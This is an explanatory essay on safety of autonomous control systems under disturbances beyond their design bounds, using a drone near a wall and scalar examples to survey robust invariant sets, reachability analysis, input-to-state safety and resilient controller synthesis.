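# Can an autonomous system that decides correctly still be unsafe when disturbances exceed its design bounds?

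## What it means to decide correctly and still be unsafe

An autonomous system is a machine that receives a goal from people and works out for itself how to reach it. A drone that holds its own position in the air is a simple example. Suppose a one-kilogram drone hovers four metres from a wall to inspect the brickwork, and its rotors can push it sideways with at most 12 newtons while also holding it up. A gust pushes it towards the wall with 14 newtons. The software correctly responds at once with full thrust away from the wall, but the remaining two newtons accelerate the drone towards the wall at two metres per second squared, and it hits the bricks two seconds later at four metres per second.

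No other command would have worked better. Without any correction, the drone would have hit the wall in less than 0.8 seconds, at more than ten metres per second. (These round numbers are illustrative and ignore the time a drone needs to tilt and the drop in the wind's force as the drone drifts with it.) If the same gust had stopped after one second, full thrust would have stopped the drone after a drift of about 1.2 metres, whereas a drone that waited would already have crashed. Good decisions therefore save the drone from some of the gusts that overpower it, but not all. The practical question is how much of the total risk comes from gusts that better decision logic can handle, and how much from gusts where only stronger motors, earlier warning or a calmer place to fly would help.

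Engineers call the gust a *disturbance*, an influence from the environment that the controller does not choose. A shove or a patch of ice would be another. The drone's *state* is the set of numbers that describe its situation at one moment, here its distance from the wall and its velocity. Two identical drones in the same state, with the same wind and the same commands, will move the same way from then on.

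The *safe set* contains the states that count as not hazardous. For this drone it might be every state with at least half a metre between the rotors and the wall, a threshold that someone has to choose. A system in the safe set cannot always be kept there. When the long gust begins, the drone is still four metres clear of the wall, but no command will keep it clear. Control theorists therefore look for robust invariant sets, which are regions where some controller can hold the system forever against every disturbance up to a stated limit.

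*Control authority* is the largest corrective effect the actuators can produce, in this case 12 newtons sideways. It depends on the motors, rotors, battery and air. Better software can apply it sooner or in a better direction, but cannot increase it.

### The control loop

The standard picture of such a machine is a loop. Sensors measure the state. The controller compares the measurements with its goal and computes a command, and the actuators (the drone's motors and rotors) turn the command into force. The controlled process (the drone's body in the air) responds to that force and to any disturbance, and the sensors measure the new state.

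Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, builds a theory of accidents on this loop. She takes four conditions for control from systems theory: the controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process, and a way to observe its state. The drone at the wall meets all four, but it cannot affect the process enough, and a yes-or-no condition does not capture that. Delays also limit the drone, because commands take time to reach the motors, the body takes time to respond, and sensors report only at intervals. Leveson notes that these lags restrict how fast and how far a controller can reduce the effects of a disturbance.

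### Three causes of harm

A machine can reach a hazardous state because its controller chose wrongly, a component failed, or a disturbance exceeded what the designers had allowed for. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on a method for finding hazards before they cause accidents, illustrate all three causes with an aircraft's automatic brakes. In each case, the hazard is too little deceleration after landing.

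In one of their scenarios, the brake controller withholds the command because the anti-skid system has made the wheel-speed signal drop briefly to zero, and the controller has concluded that the aircraft is already standing still. That decision is wrong, at least by the facts. In another, the controller sends the command but the actuator fails. In a third, the controller correctly sends the command and the brakes engage without any fault, but the runway is wet, so the wheels ride up on the water and the aircraft does not slow down. This last case belongs under the third cause if the designers planned for a drier runway with more grip.

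Older methods of safety analysis tend to miss such cases because they begin with failures. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) defines a failure as a component not operating according to its specification. Thomas points out that some failures are harmless and some unsafe scenarios involve no failure at all. He is mainly concerned with flawed requirements and unforeseen interactions between parts, but a disturbance that overpowers a motor delivering exactly its rated thrust also creates an unsafe scenario without a failure.

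Leveson separates oversized disturbances from controller faults in her diagram of the control flaws that lead to hazards. The diagram shows the control loop again, with a possible fault written beside each part. The faults beside the controller are an inadequate algorithm and an incorrect model of the process. The label "unidentified or out-of-range disturbance" is at the controlled process, on the far side of the actuators. Her text groups such disturbances with failed actuators and missing power as ways that commands can respect the safety constraints and still have the wrong result. She covers them in only one sentence and doesn't specify there how large a disturbance has to be.

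The position of that label follows from her view of safety. She calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises when the parts of a system interact within an environment and that nobody can find it by inspecting a single part. In her view, accidents happen when the system as a whole does not adequately control component failures, external disturbances or faulty interactions. She uses "control" broadly to include safety margins, maintenance and managers' decisions, such as the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. On this account, a flawless flight controller does very little to establish that the drone is safe, because the choice of motor and the decision to fly that day are part of the same system.

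Thomas formalises the situation in which no command is safe. For each context, he asks whether a hazard follows if the controller gives a certain command, and whether one follows if it withholds that command. A safe rule must withhold the command wherever giving it leads to a hazard, and give it wherever withholding it does. No rule can meet both requirements in a context where either choice leads to a hazard. His example of a possible conflict is a fire on a moving train. Passengers may fall out if the doors open, but are trapped if they stay closed. As a remedy, he suggests a passage into the neighbouring cars, which no door controller could provide.

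Thomas classes every such conflict as a flaw in the design or the requirements. By that standard, the drone has a design flaw too. This classification is useful as an instruction to engineers, but they can only make contexts of this kind rarer, not eliminate them, because a stronger gust is conceivable whatever motors they fit.

### Design bounds and the models behind them

The third cause applies only if someone set a limit. The *design bound* is the largest disturbance that the designers assumed when they built or verified the system, and an *exceedance* occurs when the actual disturbance is larger. The bound can differ from the control authority. If the drone's designers assumed gusts of up to 10 newtons and fitted rotors that can resist 12, gusts of 11 and 14 newtons are both exceedances, but the drone can withstand the first indefinitely and the second only briefly.

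A *bounded model* is one of two common ways to describe disturbances mathematically. It allows the disturbance to take any value inside a fixed set and none outside it. For example, the set might contain every force up to 10 newtons in any direction, which excludes a gust of 14 newtons. The model assigns no probabilities to the values in the set.

An *unbounded model* allows disturbances of every size, usually with larger ones being less likely. A familiar example is Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve. If gust forces towards the wall followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 4 newtons, about one value in 4,300 would exceed 14 newtons. Such a model can be used to calculate the chance that a gust exceeds a given limit, but no motor could counter every gust the model allows.

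Either way, a proof is about the model. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) explains when it extends to a real machine. If the model has the property, and the assumptions linking the model to the machine and its surroundings hold, then the machine has the property too. When a gust breaks an assumption, the proof no longer applies, but the drone will not necessarily crash, as the one-second gust shows.

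Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, and labelled them by type. More than a third of the labels concerned the mathematical form of the model, while 7.1 per cent concerned the environment and other agents, and less than 6 per cent concerned limits on actuators. They also found that researchers often express uncertainty through worst-case bounds and seldom through explicit probabilities. A reader of a result based on a worst-case bound learns that the system is safe up to that bound, but often cannot tell how likely real conditions are to stay within it.

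Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that engineers cannot verify an assumption about the environment until the environment is fixed, so they propose monitors that check the assumption while the system runs. A monitor on the drone could report within milliseconds that the wind force had passed 10 newtons, but it would add no thrust. Similarly, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) note in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that a monitor can detect when braking no longer slows a car as it should, but cannot by itself choose between braking earlier, stopping altogether and driving only in easier conditions. They add that researchers have done less work on what counts as reasonable behaviour once the desired behaviour is no longer possible.

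### Proofs about decisions and proofs about outcomes

One response is to prove things about the system's decisions instead of about the world. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) do this in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* for programs that reason with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A "belief" here is a statement the program stores as fact, though it may be false.

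Here □ means "at every future moment" and *bad* stands for any hazardous event. Safety verification usually aims to prove □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues instead aim to prove □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes that". They gloss this as the agent never believing that something bad happens. They acknowledge that their guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects".

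They had several reasons for checking the program's choices rather than the effects of those choices. A program has finitely many choices, but their physical effects are typically infinite, so the choices are far easier to check. They also hold that it is impossible to verify a system together with its environment completely. Any attempt requires a model full of assumptions, buried so deep in the code that users, and sometimes the modellers themselves, no longer see them. The hybrid automaton, the established technique for mixed digital and physical systems, scales badly as the decision logic grows complicated. It also checks a model of the software, while a certifying authority may want the software itself checked. Finally, the program often replaces a human pilot or operator while the underlying control system is already trusted, so the remaining question is whether the program would choose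 as a person would, given the same sensor readings.

Dennis and colleagues applied their method to a search-and-rescue robot that looks for a buried person on a grid of nine squares. They used a verification tool to feed the robot's program every possible sequence of sightings, and proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will find the person, they had to add three assumptions: the sensors are accurate, the person stays put, and the robot believes it has reached a square exactly when it has reached it. A slippery floor or a strong push would break the last assumption.

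The drone's sensors work, so its software registers the approaching wall, and under a strict reading even □B¬bad fails. Dennis and colleagues also make a weaker claim that still holds, that the agent always tries to reach its goals "to the best of its knowledge/beliefs/ability". A proof about decisions can offer little more than this when disturbances exceed the bound. It is still useful because it rules out one of the three causes of harm, so investigators only have to consider the other two.

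### What "correct" means

A decision can be judged correct against the true state of the system or against what the controller had registered. Leveson and Thomas use the first standard and tell analysts not to write the controller's beliefs into the description, so they count the aircraft's withholding of its brakes on a false reading as an unsafe control action. Dennis and colleagues use the second, by which the same choice could pass, since it was reasonable given that reading. The first standard is useful for finding hazards and the second for testing reasoning. The second suits the question of whether a system can decide correctly and still be unsafe, because under the first a controller could fail over facts it could not know, even if its decision logic was sound.

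A *correct decision*, then, is the best action available to the controller, given its information and its physical means at that moment. Let I be the information, U the set of actions that the hardware allows, S the safe set and T the time horizon, meaning how far ahead the decision looks. The correct action is the one in U that maximises

P(the state stays in S for the next T seconds | I, action),

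on the understanding that the controller goes on to choose equally well later. "Correct" is a comparison among options, whereas "safe" is a threshold. The highest probability on offer may be 0.999 or it may be zero, and an action that attains it is correct in either case. When it is zero, a secondary aim such as the lowest impact speed can separate the options, which is why full thrust remains the right answer for the drone. Even this definition assumes that the controller has a usable picture of its surroundings. Leahy and colleagues observe that where a system has only a minimal one, saying what would be correct is itself an unsolved problem.

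Each of the three ingredients can change the verdict. With stronger rotors, U grows and the gust becomes manageable. With half a second of warning, I grows, and the drone could use that time to accelerate away from the wall with the same available thrust as before. The same gust, even if it lasted three seconds, would then leave the drone more than fourteen metres from the wall.

The time horizon makes the largest difference. Over two seconds, the only question is how to tilt the rotors. Over an hour, the options include landing, inspecting the sheltered side of the building first, or not taking off. In their example of aircraft and storms, Leveson and Thomas define the hazard as an aircraft harmed by the weather, rather than the weather itself, because designers can't control the weather. They say this hazard can be prevented by building the aircraft to withstand the weather or by keeping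 it away. Whether to keep it away is a decision, and that decision can be wrong even if every command after take-off is right. Engineers often write such limits down as an *operational design domain*, the stated conditions, such as weather and road type, in which they intend an automated system to work. Someone may therefore object that a system that decided correctly would have stayed out of the wind. The strength of that objection depends on what the system, or the people who sent it up, could have known before take-off.

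## Proofs for disturbances with a fixed limit

Whether the drone should have stayed on the ground depends on how much wind it can withstand, which its designers can calculate before it flies. The simplest way is to assume a fixed limit on the wind force and work out what the best possible controller could achieve against every wind up to that limit.

### Regions that a controller can hold

In a bounded model, time advances in steps and the state changes according to

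x⁺ = f(x, u, w), with u in U and w in W.

Here x is the current state, x⁺ is the state one step later, u is the command and w is the disturbance. The function f describes the machine's physics. U is again the set of commands the hardware allows, and W is the set of disturbances the designers assumed.

A set Ω of states is a robust invariant set if, for every x in Ω, there is a command u in U such that f(x, u, w) lies in Ω for every w in W. A system that starts in Ω can therefore stay there indefinitely by applying such a command at each step. If Ω also lies inside the safe set, the system never becomes hazardous as long as the disturbances stay in W.

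Engineers were working on problems of this kind by the 1960s, including Witsenhausen in his Massachusetts Institute of Technology report *Minimax Controls of Uncertain Systems* (1966). In *A minimax control problem for sampled linear systems* (1968), he considered a machine with a limited control force and a limited disturbance, whose controller learns the state only at fixed moments. He defined the guaranteed performance of a control law as the highest cost that any permitted disturbance could cause, and sought the law that made this cost lowest.

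Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, replaced the cost function with a region where the state has to stay. They had in mind chemical plants that must keep away from a critical region, and spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere. In such cases, engineers may need certainty that a tolerance will hold, or they may know the range of a disturbance but not its probabilities.

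### Who moves first

Bertsekas and Rhodes describe the problem as a game between the controller and an opponent called Nature. Nature picks the starting state. The controller then picks a command, Nature picks a disturbance, and the two keep alternating, each knowing all the earlier moves. The same mathematics applies to disturbances that nobody chooses, such as wind, because a guarantee against every possible disturbance has to cover the most damaging one, which is the one such an opponent would pick.

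What a controller can guarantee depends on whether it must act before seeing the disturbance. The definition of a robust invariant set requires one command that works for every disturbance, written ∃u ∀w ("there is a u such that, for all w"). If the controller could see each disturbance before responding, it would need only some command for each disturbance, written ∀w ∃u, which is easier to satisfy. Bertsekas and Rhodes illustrate the difference with a pursuit. The evader can escape from some positions even if it announces each move in advance, and the pursuer can force a capture from others even if it does the same. From the remaining positions, neither can guarantee success while announcing its moves in advance, and whoever sees the other's move first has the advantage.

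Their method for finding the region works backwards from the last step. It starts with the set of states where the system must end up and shrinks that set to leave room for the disturbance. A system aimed at the smaller set will then land in the full one, whatever value w takes within its limit. The method next collects all the states from which some command reaches the smaller set and discards any that are hazardous. The system must be in one of the remaining states one step earlier, and repeating the procedure gives the set for the step before that.

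From any state outside the resulting region, disturbances within the fixed limit can force the system out of bounds whatever the controller does, so better decision logic cannot enlarge the region. This two-sided result requires exact measurements of the state. For noisy measurements, Bertsekas and Rhodes found conditions that guarantee success, but they did not show that success is impossible without them.

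The calculation covers a fixed number of steps. *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (Bertsekas, 1972) extended it to an unlimited number. Let R(X) be the set of states in X from which some command keeps the next state in X against every permitted disturbance. A controller can keep the state in X forever exactly when R(X) = X, and X is then called a robust invariant set. If R(X) is smaller than X, there may still be a largest part of X in which a controller can keep the state forever. The natural way to find that part is to apply R repeatedly, removing the states from which no controller can guarantee staying in X for one step, then two steps, and so on.

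Repeated cutting usually leads to the right region, but Bertsekas found exceptions. In one of his examples, whose equation has a jump at zero, a controller can keep the state inside for any number of steps chosen in advance, but no controller can keep it there forever. He showed that the cutting leads to the right region if the sets involved are compact, which in ordinary space means closed and bounded. Any calculation with finitely many states, as on a digital computer, meets this condition.

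### A worked example

A system with one number as its state is enough to show how the region depends on the bound:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 1 and safe set |x| ≤ 2.

Without control, each step multiplies the distance from zero by 1.2. A broom balanced on a hand behaves roughly like this, since it falls faster the further it leans. Let b be the largest value of |w|. Because the equation is linear and the limits are symmetric, the largest region a controller can keep the system inside is an interval from −r to r.

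There are two conditions on r. After the command takes effect, and before the disturbance is added, the state must be within r − b of zero to leave room for a push in either direction. That is possible only if r ≥ b. The controller must also be able to bring the state that close from the edge of the interval, where the strongest correction gives 1.2r − 1. So 1.2r − 1 ≤ r − b, which simplifies to r ≤ 5(1 − b). Together,

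b ≤ r ≤ 5(1 − b).

The controller can hold the whole safe set, r = 2, if b is at most 0.6. For larger b, up to 1/1.2 (about 0.83), it can hold only a smaller interval. At b = 1/1.2 the lower and upper bounds on r are equal, and above that value no r satisfies both conditions.

| Largest disturbance b | Region held if the command comes first | Region held if the controller sees w first |
|---|---|---|
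| 0.6 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| 0.7 | −1.5 to 1.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.8 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 0.83 | −0.83 to 0.83 | −0.83 to 0.83 |
| 0.9 | none | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 1.0 | none | only 0 |

The region in the middle column is still about 1.7 units wide at the largest bound for which it exists, and beyond that bound it vanishes abruptly. A controller that observes each disturbance before acting does not need the room on either side, so the condition r ≥ b no longer applies and some region remains until b reaches 1, where the disturbance is as strong as the actuator.

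Suppose that w is 0.9 at every step, the system starts at zero, and the controller is given only the bound |w| ≤ 0.9. Its best first command in the worst case is zero, because the push could come from either side and a correction in the wrong direction would add to it. The push moves the state to 0.9. The controller then applies its full correction at every step, but the state still grows through 0.98, 1.08, 1.19, 1.33, 1.50, 1.69 and 1.93, and leaves the safe set at step nine, when it reaches 2.22. Bertsekas's cutting procedure also gives nine steps, since the set of states that can be kept safe for eight steps runs from about −0.85 to 0.85 and the set for nine steps is empty.

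Each of those nine commands was correct in the sense defined earlier, with the worst case used in place of the missing probabilities. A controller that knew about the steady push in advance would have applied −0.9 and kept the state at zero forever. Learning about the push one step later would not have helped, because the state would already be at 0.9, where even the full correction leaves it at 0.98, and the controller would never again be strong enough to bring it back to zero.

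The system also has a point of no return at x = 5, where the state grows to 6 and the strongest correction only brings it back to 5. Beyond 5, no controller can return it to the safe set, even if every later disturbance is zero. Between 2 and 5, the state is hazardous, but a controller can still return it to the safe set if disturbances are small enough. If disturbances of 0.6 continue in the worst direction, the point of no return drops to 2, the edge of the safe set.

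### Continuous time

Real machines move continuously, and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the same kind of region without dividing time into steps. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. The *effective* unsafe set includes every situation in which the aircraft are already closer than that, which is the actual hazard, and every situation in which the worst disturbance can bring them too close despite the best control.

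To find that set, start with a function g(x) that measures how far the state is from the hazard. It is positive outside the hazardous region, zero at its edge and negative inside. Let V(x, t) be the value of g at the end of the period if the system starts from x at time t, the controller tries to make the final value as large as possible and the disturbance is as damaging as possible. Time runs from a negative t up to 0, so V(x, 0) is simply g(x). Earlier values follow from

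∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w) = 0.

The gradient ∇V points in the direction in which V increases fastest, and f is now the velocity of the state. At each point, the equation combines the command that most increases V with the disturbance that most decreases it. From any state where V is above zero, a controller that applies the maximising command ensures that the system is safe at the end of the period. A closely related equation covers hazards at any moment during the period, which is what safety usually requires.

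Continuous time has no turns, so the order of moves needs another definition. Bansal and colleagues let the disturbance depend on the controller's present and past commands, but not on future ones. They call this an instantaneous informational advantage. They add that a real disturbance need not react to the controller. Among all possible disturbances, one will happen to be the worst for the commands the controller gives.

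We can work out the safe distance for the drone at the wall by hand. As before, the design bound is 10 newtons and the threshold is half a metre. The worst wind blows steadily towards the wall, and the best response is the full 12 newtons away from it. This leaves 2 newtons to slow a one-kilogram drone, so it needs v²/4 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. The drone can stay safe exactly when it is at least 0.5 + v²/4 metres from the wall. At two metres per second that is 1.5 metres, compared with about 0.67 metres in still air.

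The calculation had only two variables, distance and speed. A computer normally solves the equation on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points. A drone's position, velocity, tilt and rotation take twelve variables, which would need 10²⁴ points. Bansal and colleagues review ways around this, mainly splitting a system into smaller parts that a computer can handle separately. But for many machines, designers know only an approximation of the region that a perfect controller could hold.

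### How far outside?

A disturbance that exceeds the design bound need not be disastrous, as the one-second gust showed. In the scalar example with a bound of 0.6, a system at x = 1 that receives one push of 1.5 while correcting fully lands at 1.7, still inside the safe set. The same push from the edge of the set, at x = 2, moves the system outside to 2.9, but two full corrections bring it back if the disturbance then stops.

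Robust invariance cannot express such differences. Bertsekas noted that his formulation penalises large and small departures from the region equally, and that this may be undesirable. Input-to-state safety addresses the problem by setting a limit, which depends on the size of the disturbance, on how far the system can leave its safe set. *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (Lyu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to 2006 work on controllers that must not overshoot their targets. Unlike ordinary robust safety, input-to-state safety does not require the designer to know a fixed set that contains the disturbance.

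The derivation begins with a function h(x) that measures the safety margin. The safe set is h(x) ≥ 0, and h falls below zero as the system moves further outside. Without disturbances, a controller can keep the system safe by ensuring that

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it cannot shrink at all. A function h for which some command can always satisfy such a condition is called a control barrier function.

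Now add a disturbance d of size at most δ to the velocity of the state. If a is the steepness of h at the present state (the length of its gradient), the disturbance can reduce ḣ by at most aδ. To prepare for this, the controller aims for a stricter condition and adds a²/ε to the right-hand side, where ε is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin then obeys

ḣ ≥ −αh + a²/ε − aδ.

For any steepness a, the last two terms together are never below −εδ²/4. (Completing the square shows this: they equal (a/√ε − δ√ε/2)² − εδ²/4.) Therefore

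ḣ ≥ −αh − εδ²/4.

When h has fallen to −εδ²/(4α), the right-hand side is zero and the margin can fall no further. A system that starts in the safe set thus remains in the enlarged set

h(x) + γ(δ) ≥ 0, with γ(δ) = εδ²/(4α).

Here δ is the largest value of ‖d‖, the size of the disturbance. If α = 1 and ε = 0.4, a disturbance of size 1 can push the margin down to −0.1, and one of size 2 can push it to −0.4. The same controller gives both guarantees without advance information about the disturbance.

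Even in theory the enlargement may have a limit. *Input-to-State Safe Backstepping* (Cohen, Ong and Ames, 2026) defines input-to-state safety only for disturbances below a certain size, at which γ reaches the lowest value that h can take. It also distinguishes *matched* disturbances, which act in a direction in which the controller can push back at once, from *unmatched* ones, which don't. A sideways gust on a drone is unmatched because the drone has to tilt before its rotors can push sideways. If disturbances are matched and commands are unlimited, any barrier function designed for calm conditions also works in disturbed ones. Unmatched disturbances generally require a new function. Cohen and colleagues show how to construct one for two classes of systems and demonstrate the method in simulations of a pendulum and a drone.

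### What limited actuators take away

The derivation assumed that the controller could always produce the extra a²/ε. For example, suppose a point moves along a line at a speed equal to its command plus the disturbance, and h is its distance from the hazard, so that a = 1. At the edge of the safe set, the controller must command a speed of at least 1/ε away from the hazard, which is 2.5 when ε = 0.4. If the actuator has a limit of 1, the designer has to accept an ε of at least 1 and a larger possible violation.

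Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, derive the exact condition for general systems in which the disturbance acts through the same channel as the command. Let q measure how strongly commands affect h at the present state. Let c combine the drift of the system with the decrease in h that the barrier condition permits, and let σ be the largest contribution to ḣ that the actuators can make. Some available command satisfies the stricter condition exactly when

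ε ≥ q²/(c + σ),

provided that c + σ is positive. If it is negative, the actuators can't meet even the condition for calm conditions, and no choice of ε helps.

A designer can easily overlook actuator limits, as a simulation by Li, Chen and Dimarogonas shows. They disturb a two-variable system with a force that swings between −3 and 3, and try several settings of a rule that makes ε smaller near the edge of the safe set. With some settings, the state stays inside the enlarged set but the command exceeds the actuator limit of 15. The most cautious setting adds a correction of about 55 at the edge. The safety proof assumes unlimited force, so it does not apply to a machine with this limit. They therefore choose the settings before operation, so that an available command satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set. A system that a disturbance has already pushed out of that set also needs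 enough force in the surrounding band.

The same problem arises in recent work that does not model a disturbance explicitly. *Enforcing Mixed State-Input Constraints with Multiple Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that the command needed for safety may lie outside the range the hardware allows. According to *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), verifying that a given margin function works is notoriously hard when the input limits are tight. Both papers use backup controllers. The designer finds a small region in which a simple backup controller can keep the system, then allows only states from which that controller can reach the region in time. This gives a valid guarantee with limited actuators, but the set of allowed states depends on how good the backup controller is and may be smaller than the set the best controller could keep safe.

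The scalar example shows why an enlarged set may not exist. When b is above 0.6, the controller can't hold the interval from −2 to 2, and the condition r ≤ 5(1 − b) rules out every larger interval too, because the system's own growth increases with distance while the correction stays at 1. When b is below 0.6, the controller can hold the safe set without enlarging it. Input-to-state safety therefore gives no extra protection against sustained disturbances in this system.

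If the growth factor is 0.8 instead of 1.2, deviations shrink on their own, and the same actuator can hold the whole safe set up to b = 1.4. The state stays within 2.5 of zero at b = 1.5 and within 5 at b = 2. For every bound, there is some interval that the controller can hold. In such a system, a disturbance beyond the design bound causes a violation in proportion to the excess, and the violation always ends after conditions return to normal.

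Lyu and colleagues find a similar distinction in a broad class of safety controllers when the actuators respond more or less strongly than the design assumes. The controllers can keep a safety margin against such errors, but the safe set may attract the state only from nearby, so a large disturbance, even a bounded one, can carry the system too far away to return. The researchers show how to modify the controllers so that the safe set attracts the state from everywhere. This requires more control effort, which a machine can't supply if its actuators are already at their limit.

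### Counting disturbances

Input-to-state safety measures the size of an exceedance. Another approach counts how many exceedances a controller can withstand. Dallal, Neider and Tabuada introduced this approach for systems with finitely many states, and *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) extended it from safety to a much wider range of goals.

They describe the system as a graph and the task as a game between the controller and its environment. Ordinary moves follow the solid edges. Some states also have *disturbance edges*, which occasionally override the controller's move and take the system to another state. The environment does not decide when this happens. If it could, it would cause disturbances at every step, and hardly any task would remain possible. They treat disturbances as rare but assume nothing about their frequency or distribution.

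The *resilience* of a state is the smallest number of disturbances that can defeat the best controller from there. From a state with resilience 3, the best controller succeeds despite any two disturbances, but three can make it fail. Resilience 0 means that the controller can't guarantee success even without disturbances. Resilience can also take two infinite values: the lower means that the controller can withstand any finite number of disturbances, and the higher means that it can withstand infinitely many.

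Neider and colleagues illustrate the scale with a girl named Alice, whose father repeatedly asks her for water from a well. If she sends her little brother, he may drop the jug, and one such accident is a disaster. If she sends her older brother, her father may get angry, which is tolerable unless it keeps happening forever. If she goes herself, nothing can go wrong. In a model without disturbances, all three plans would be equally good.

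As a small example, consider a robot on a flat roof with three lanes, numbered 1 to 3 from the edge inward. The drop is lane 0. At each step the robot can stay in its lane or move to a neighbouring one. A slip overrides the robot's command and moves it one lane toward the edge.

- From lane 1, one slip is fatal, so its resilience is 1.
- From lane 2, a slip leads to lane 1, where another is fatal. The robot may climb back in between, but a second slip can come before it does. The resilience is 2.
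- From lane 3, by the same reasoning, the resilience is 3.

If there is also a shed next to lane 3, and the robot can't slip inside the shed, then a robot that stays there has the highest possible resilience. Walking to the shed from lane 3 does not raise the resilience of lane 3, because slips can interrupt the walk.

On a dry roof, staying in lane 1 and staying in lane 3 both work perfectly. Once slips are possible, a robot in lane 3 can survive two more slips than a robot in lane 1 with the same motors and sensors, so better decision logic reduces the danger here. But the benefit depends on the task. If the robot has to clean a gutter in lane 1 again and again, its resilience is 1 wherever it starts, because every successful plan eventually takes it to a place where a single slip is fatal. Neider and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in one of their graphs, where the controller can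 avoid a risky state only by giving up its goal.

An algorithm computes the resilience of every state by repeatedly solving the ordinary game without disturbances. The number of repetitions grows in proportion to the size of the graph, so the extra computation is modest for many kinds of goals. The best strategies also need no more memory than strategies for the ordinary game.

Samuel, Mallik and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design*, decide where to place the disturbance edges by using a narrow bound for normal disturbances and a wide bound for occasional spikes. In their example, a robot serves coffee in an office where someone may have spilled water on the floor. If the designers assume that every spot may be wet at every moment, no controller can guarantee that the coffee arrives. If they ignore the water, the robot may pass close to a door frame and slip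 into it. Their program divides the range of states into small cells and, for each cell, computes which cells the robot can reach under each bound. Transitions that occur only under the wide bound become disturbance edges. The resulting controller is correct in normal conditions and, up to the accuracy of the grid, tolerates as many spikes as possible.

The same analysis applies to the scalar example. Suppose normal disturbances are at most 0.4 and spikes are at most 1, which is as strong as the actuator. Starting at zero, the system survives any four spikes. Five consecutive spikes in the same direction move the state to 1, 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 and then 2.07, which is outside the safe set. If spikes come only at every other step, the controller can recover in between, and the system survives them indefinitely. Five spikes can therefore push the system out of the safe set or be harmless, depending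 on their spacing, but resilience depends only on the total number of spikes, under the worst timing.

Samuel and colleagues object to assigning probabilities to the spikes because the probabilities are often hard to obtain, and because a high probability of success doesn't show whether the system is certain to succeed when no spikes occur. These are good reasons to want the count, but it can't replace the probabilities, since a resilience of 5 is excellent if spikes come once a decade and poor if they come in bursts every afternoon.

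### Which changes a controller tolerates

Resilience concerns temporary disturbances. In *On tolerance of discrete systems with respect to transition perturbations*, Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues (2021) instead consider lasting changes to the environment. They start from a finished controller and ask which transitions can be added to the model without making the controller fail. They define the controller's *tolerance* as the collection of all such sets of extra transitions, each as large as possible.

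In their example, one drone observes a building while another patrols it, and the observer must never be in the same place as the patrol. The designers assume that the patrol always flies clockwise. One controller keeps the observer at a separate location and lets it come closer only when the patrol is far away. Another keeps it two places behind the patrol. Both work perfectly under this assumption. If the patrol turns round, the first controller still avoids it, but the second can fly the observer straight into it. The controllers' tolerances show this difference even if nobody has considered that the patrol might turn round.

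For safety goals, Meira-Góes and colleagues prove that a single set of extra transitions represents everything a controller tolerates, which makes the calculation much faster. They compute this set for a four-state graph in which state 3 is hazardous and the controller always gives the command b. The controller tolerates every extra transition except those that lead directly from states 1, 2 or 4 to state 3 under b.

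On the roof, a controller that always heads for lane 3 tolerates any number of slips from lane 3 to lane 2 and from lane 2 to lane 1 if a railing prevents the slip from lane 1 over the edge. Without the railing, it cannot tolerate all three kinds of slip together, because an added transition can occur any number of times. Resilience is a finer measure here, since the robot in lane 3 survives any two slips even without a railing. But designers can tell from the tolerance exactly which transition they have to prevent.

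### The price of a wide bound

All these methods require a designer to specify which disturbances to consider. A robust invariant set depends on the disturbance set W. Samuel and colleagues replace one bound with two, but their count does not cover spikes beyond the wider bound. A graph includes only the disturbance edges that a person or program added.

Designing the drone for stronger wind means keeping it farther from the wall. At four metres per second, a drone designed for wind forces of up to 8 newtons must stay at least 2.5 metres away. The distance rises to 4.5 metres for 10 newtons, 8.5 metres for 11 newtons and 16.5 metres for 11.5 newtons. Each added newton increases the distance by more than the last because it takes up a larger share of the thrust left for braking. At 12 newtons, no distance is enough to stop a drone that is already moving towards the wall.

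*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a dilemma for robots that learn by trial and error. If the designers assume a wide bound on disturbances, the computed safe region shrinks and the robot has little freedom to learn. If the bound is too narrow to include the disturbances that actually occur, the safety guarantees may not apply to the real robot.

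Fisac and colleagues let the bound vary from state to state and revise it as measurements arrive. Such a bound can be narrower where the robot has data and wider where it has none, so it wastes less of the usable region. The robot may take any action inside the safe region, and the safety controller takes over at the edge, or earlier if the measurements no longer fit the model. The researchers tested this on a small drone exposed to a fan it had not encountered before. But they acknowledge that the guarantees still require the estimated bound to contain the true disturbance, at least at the states where safety depends on it.

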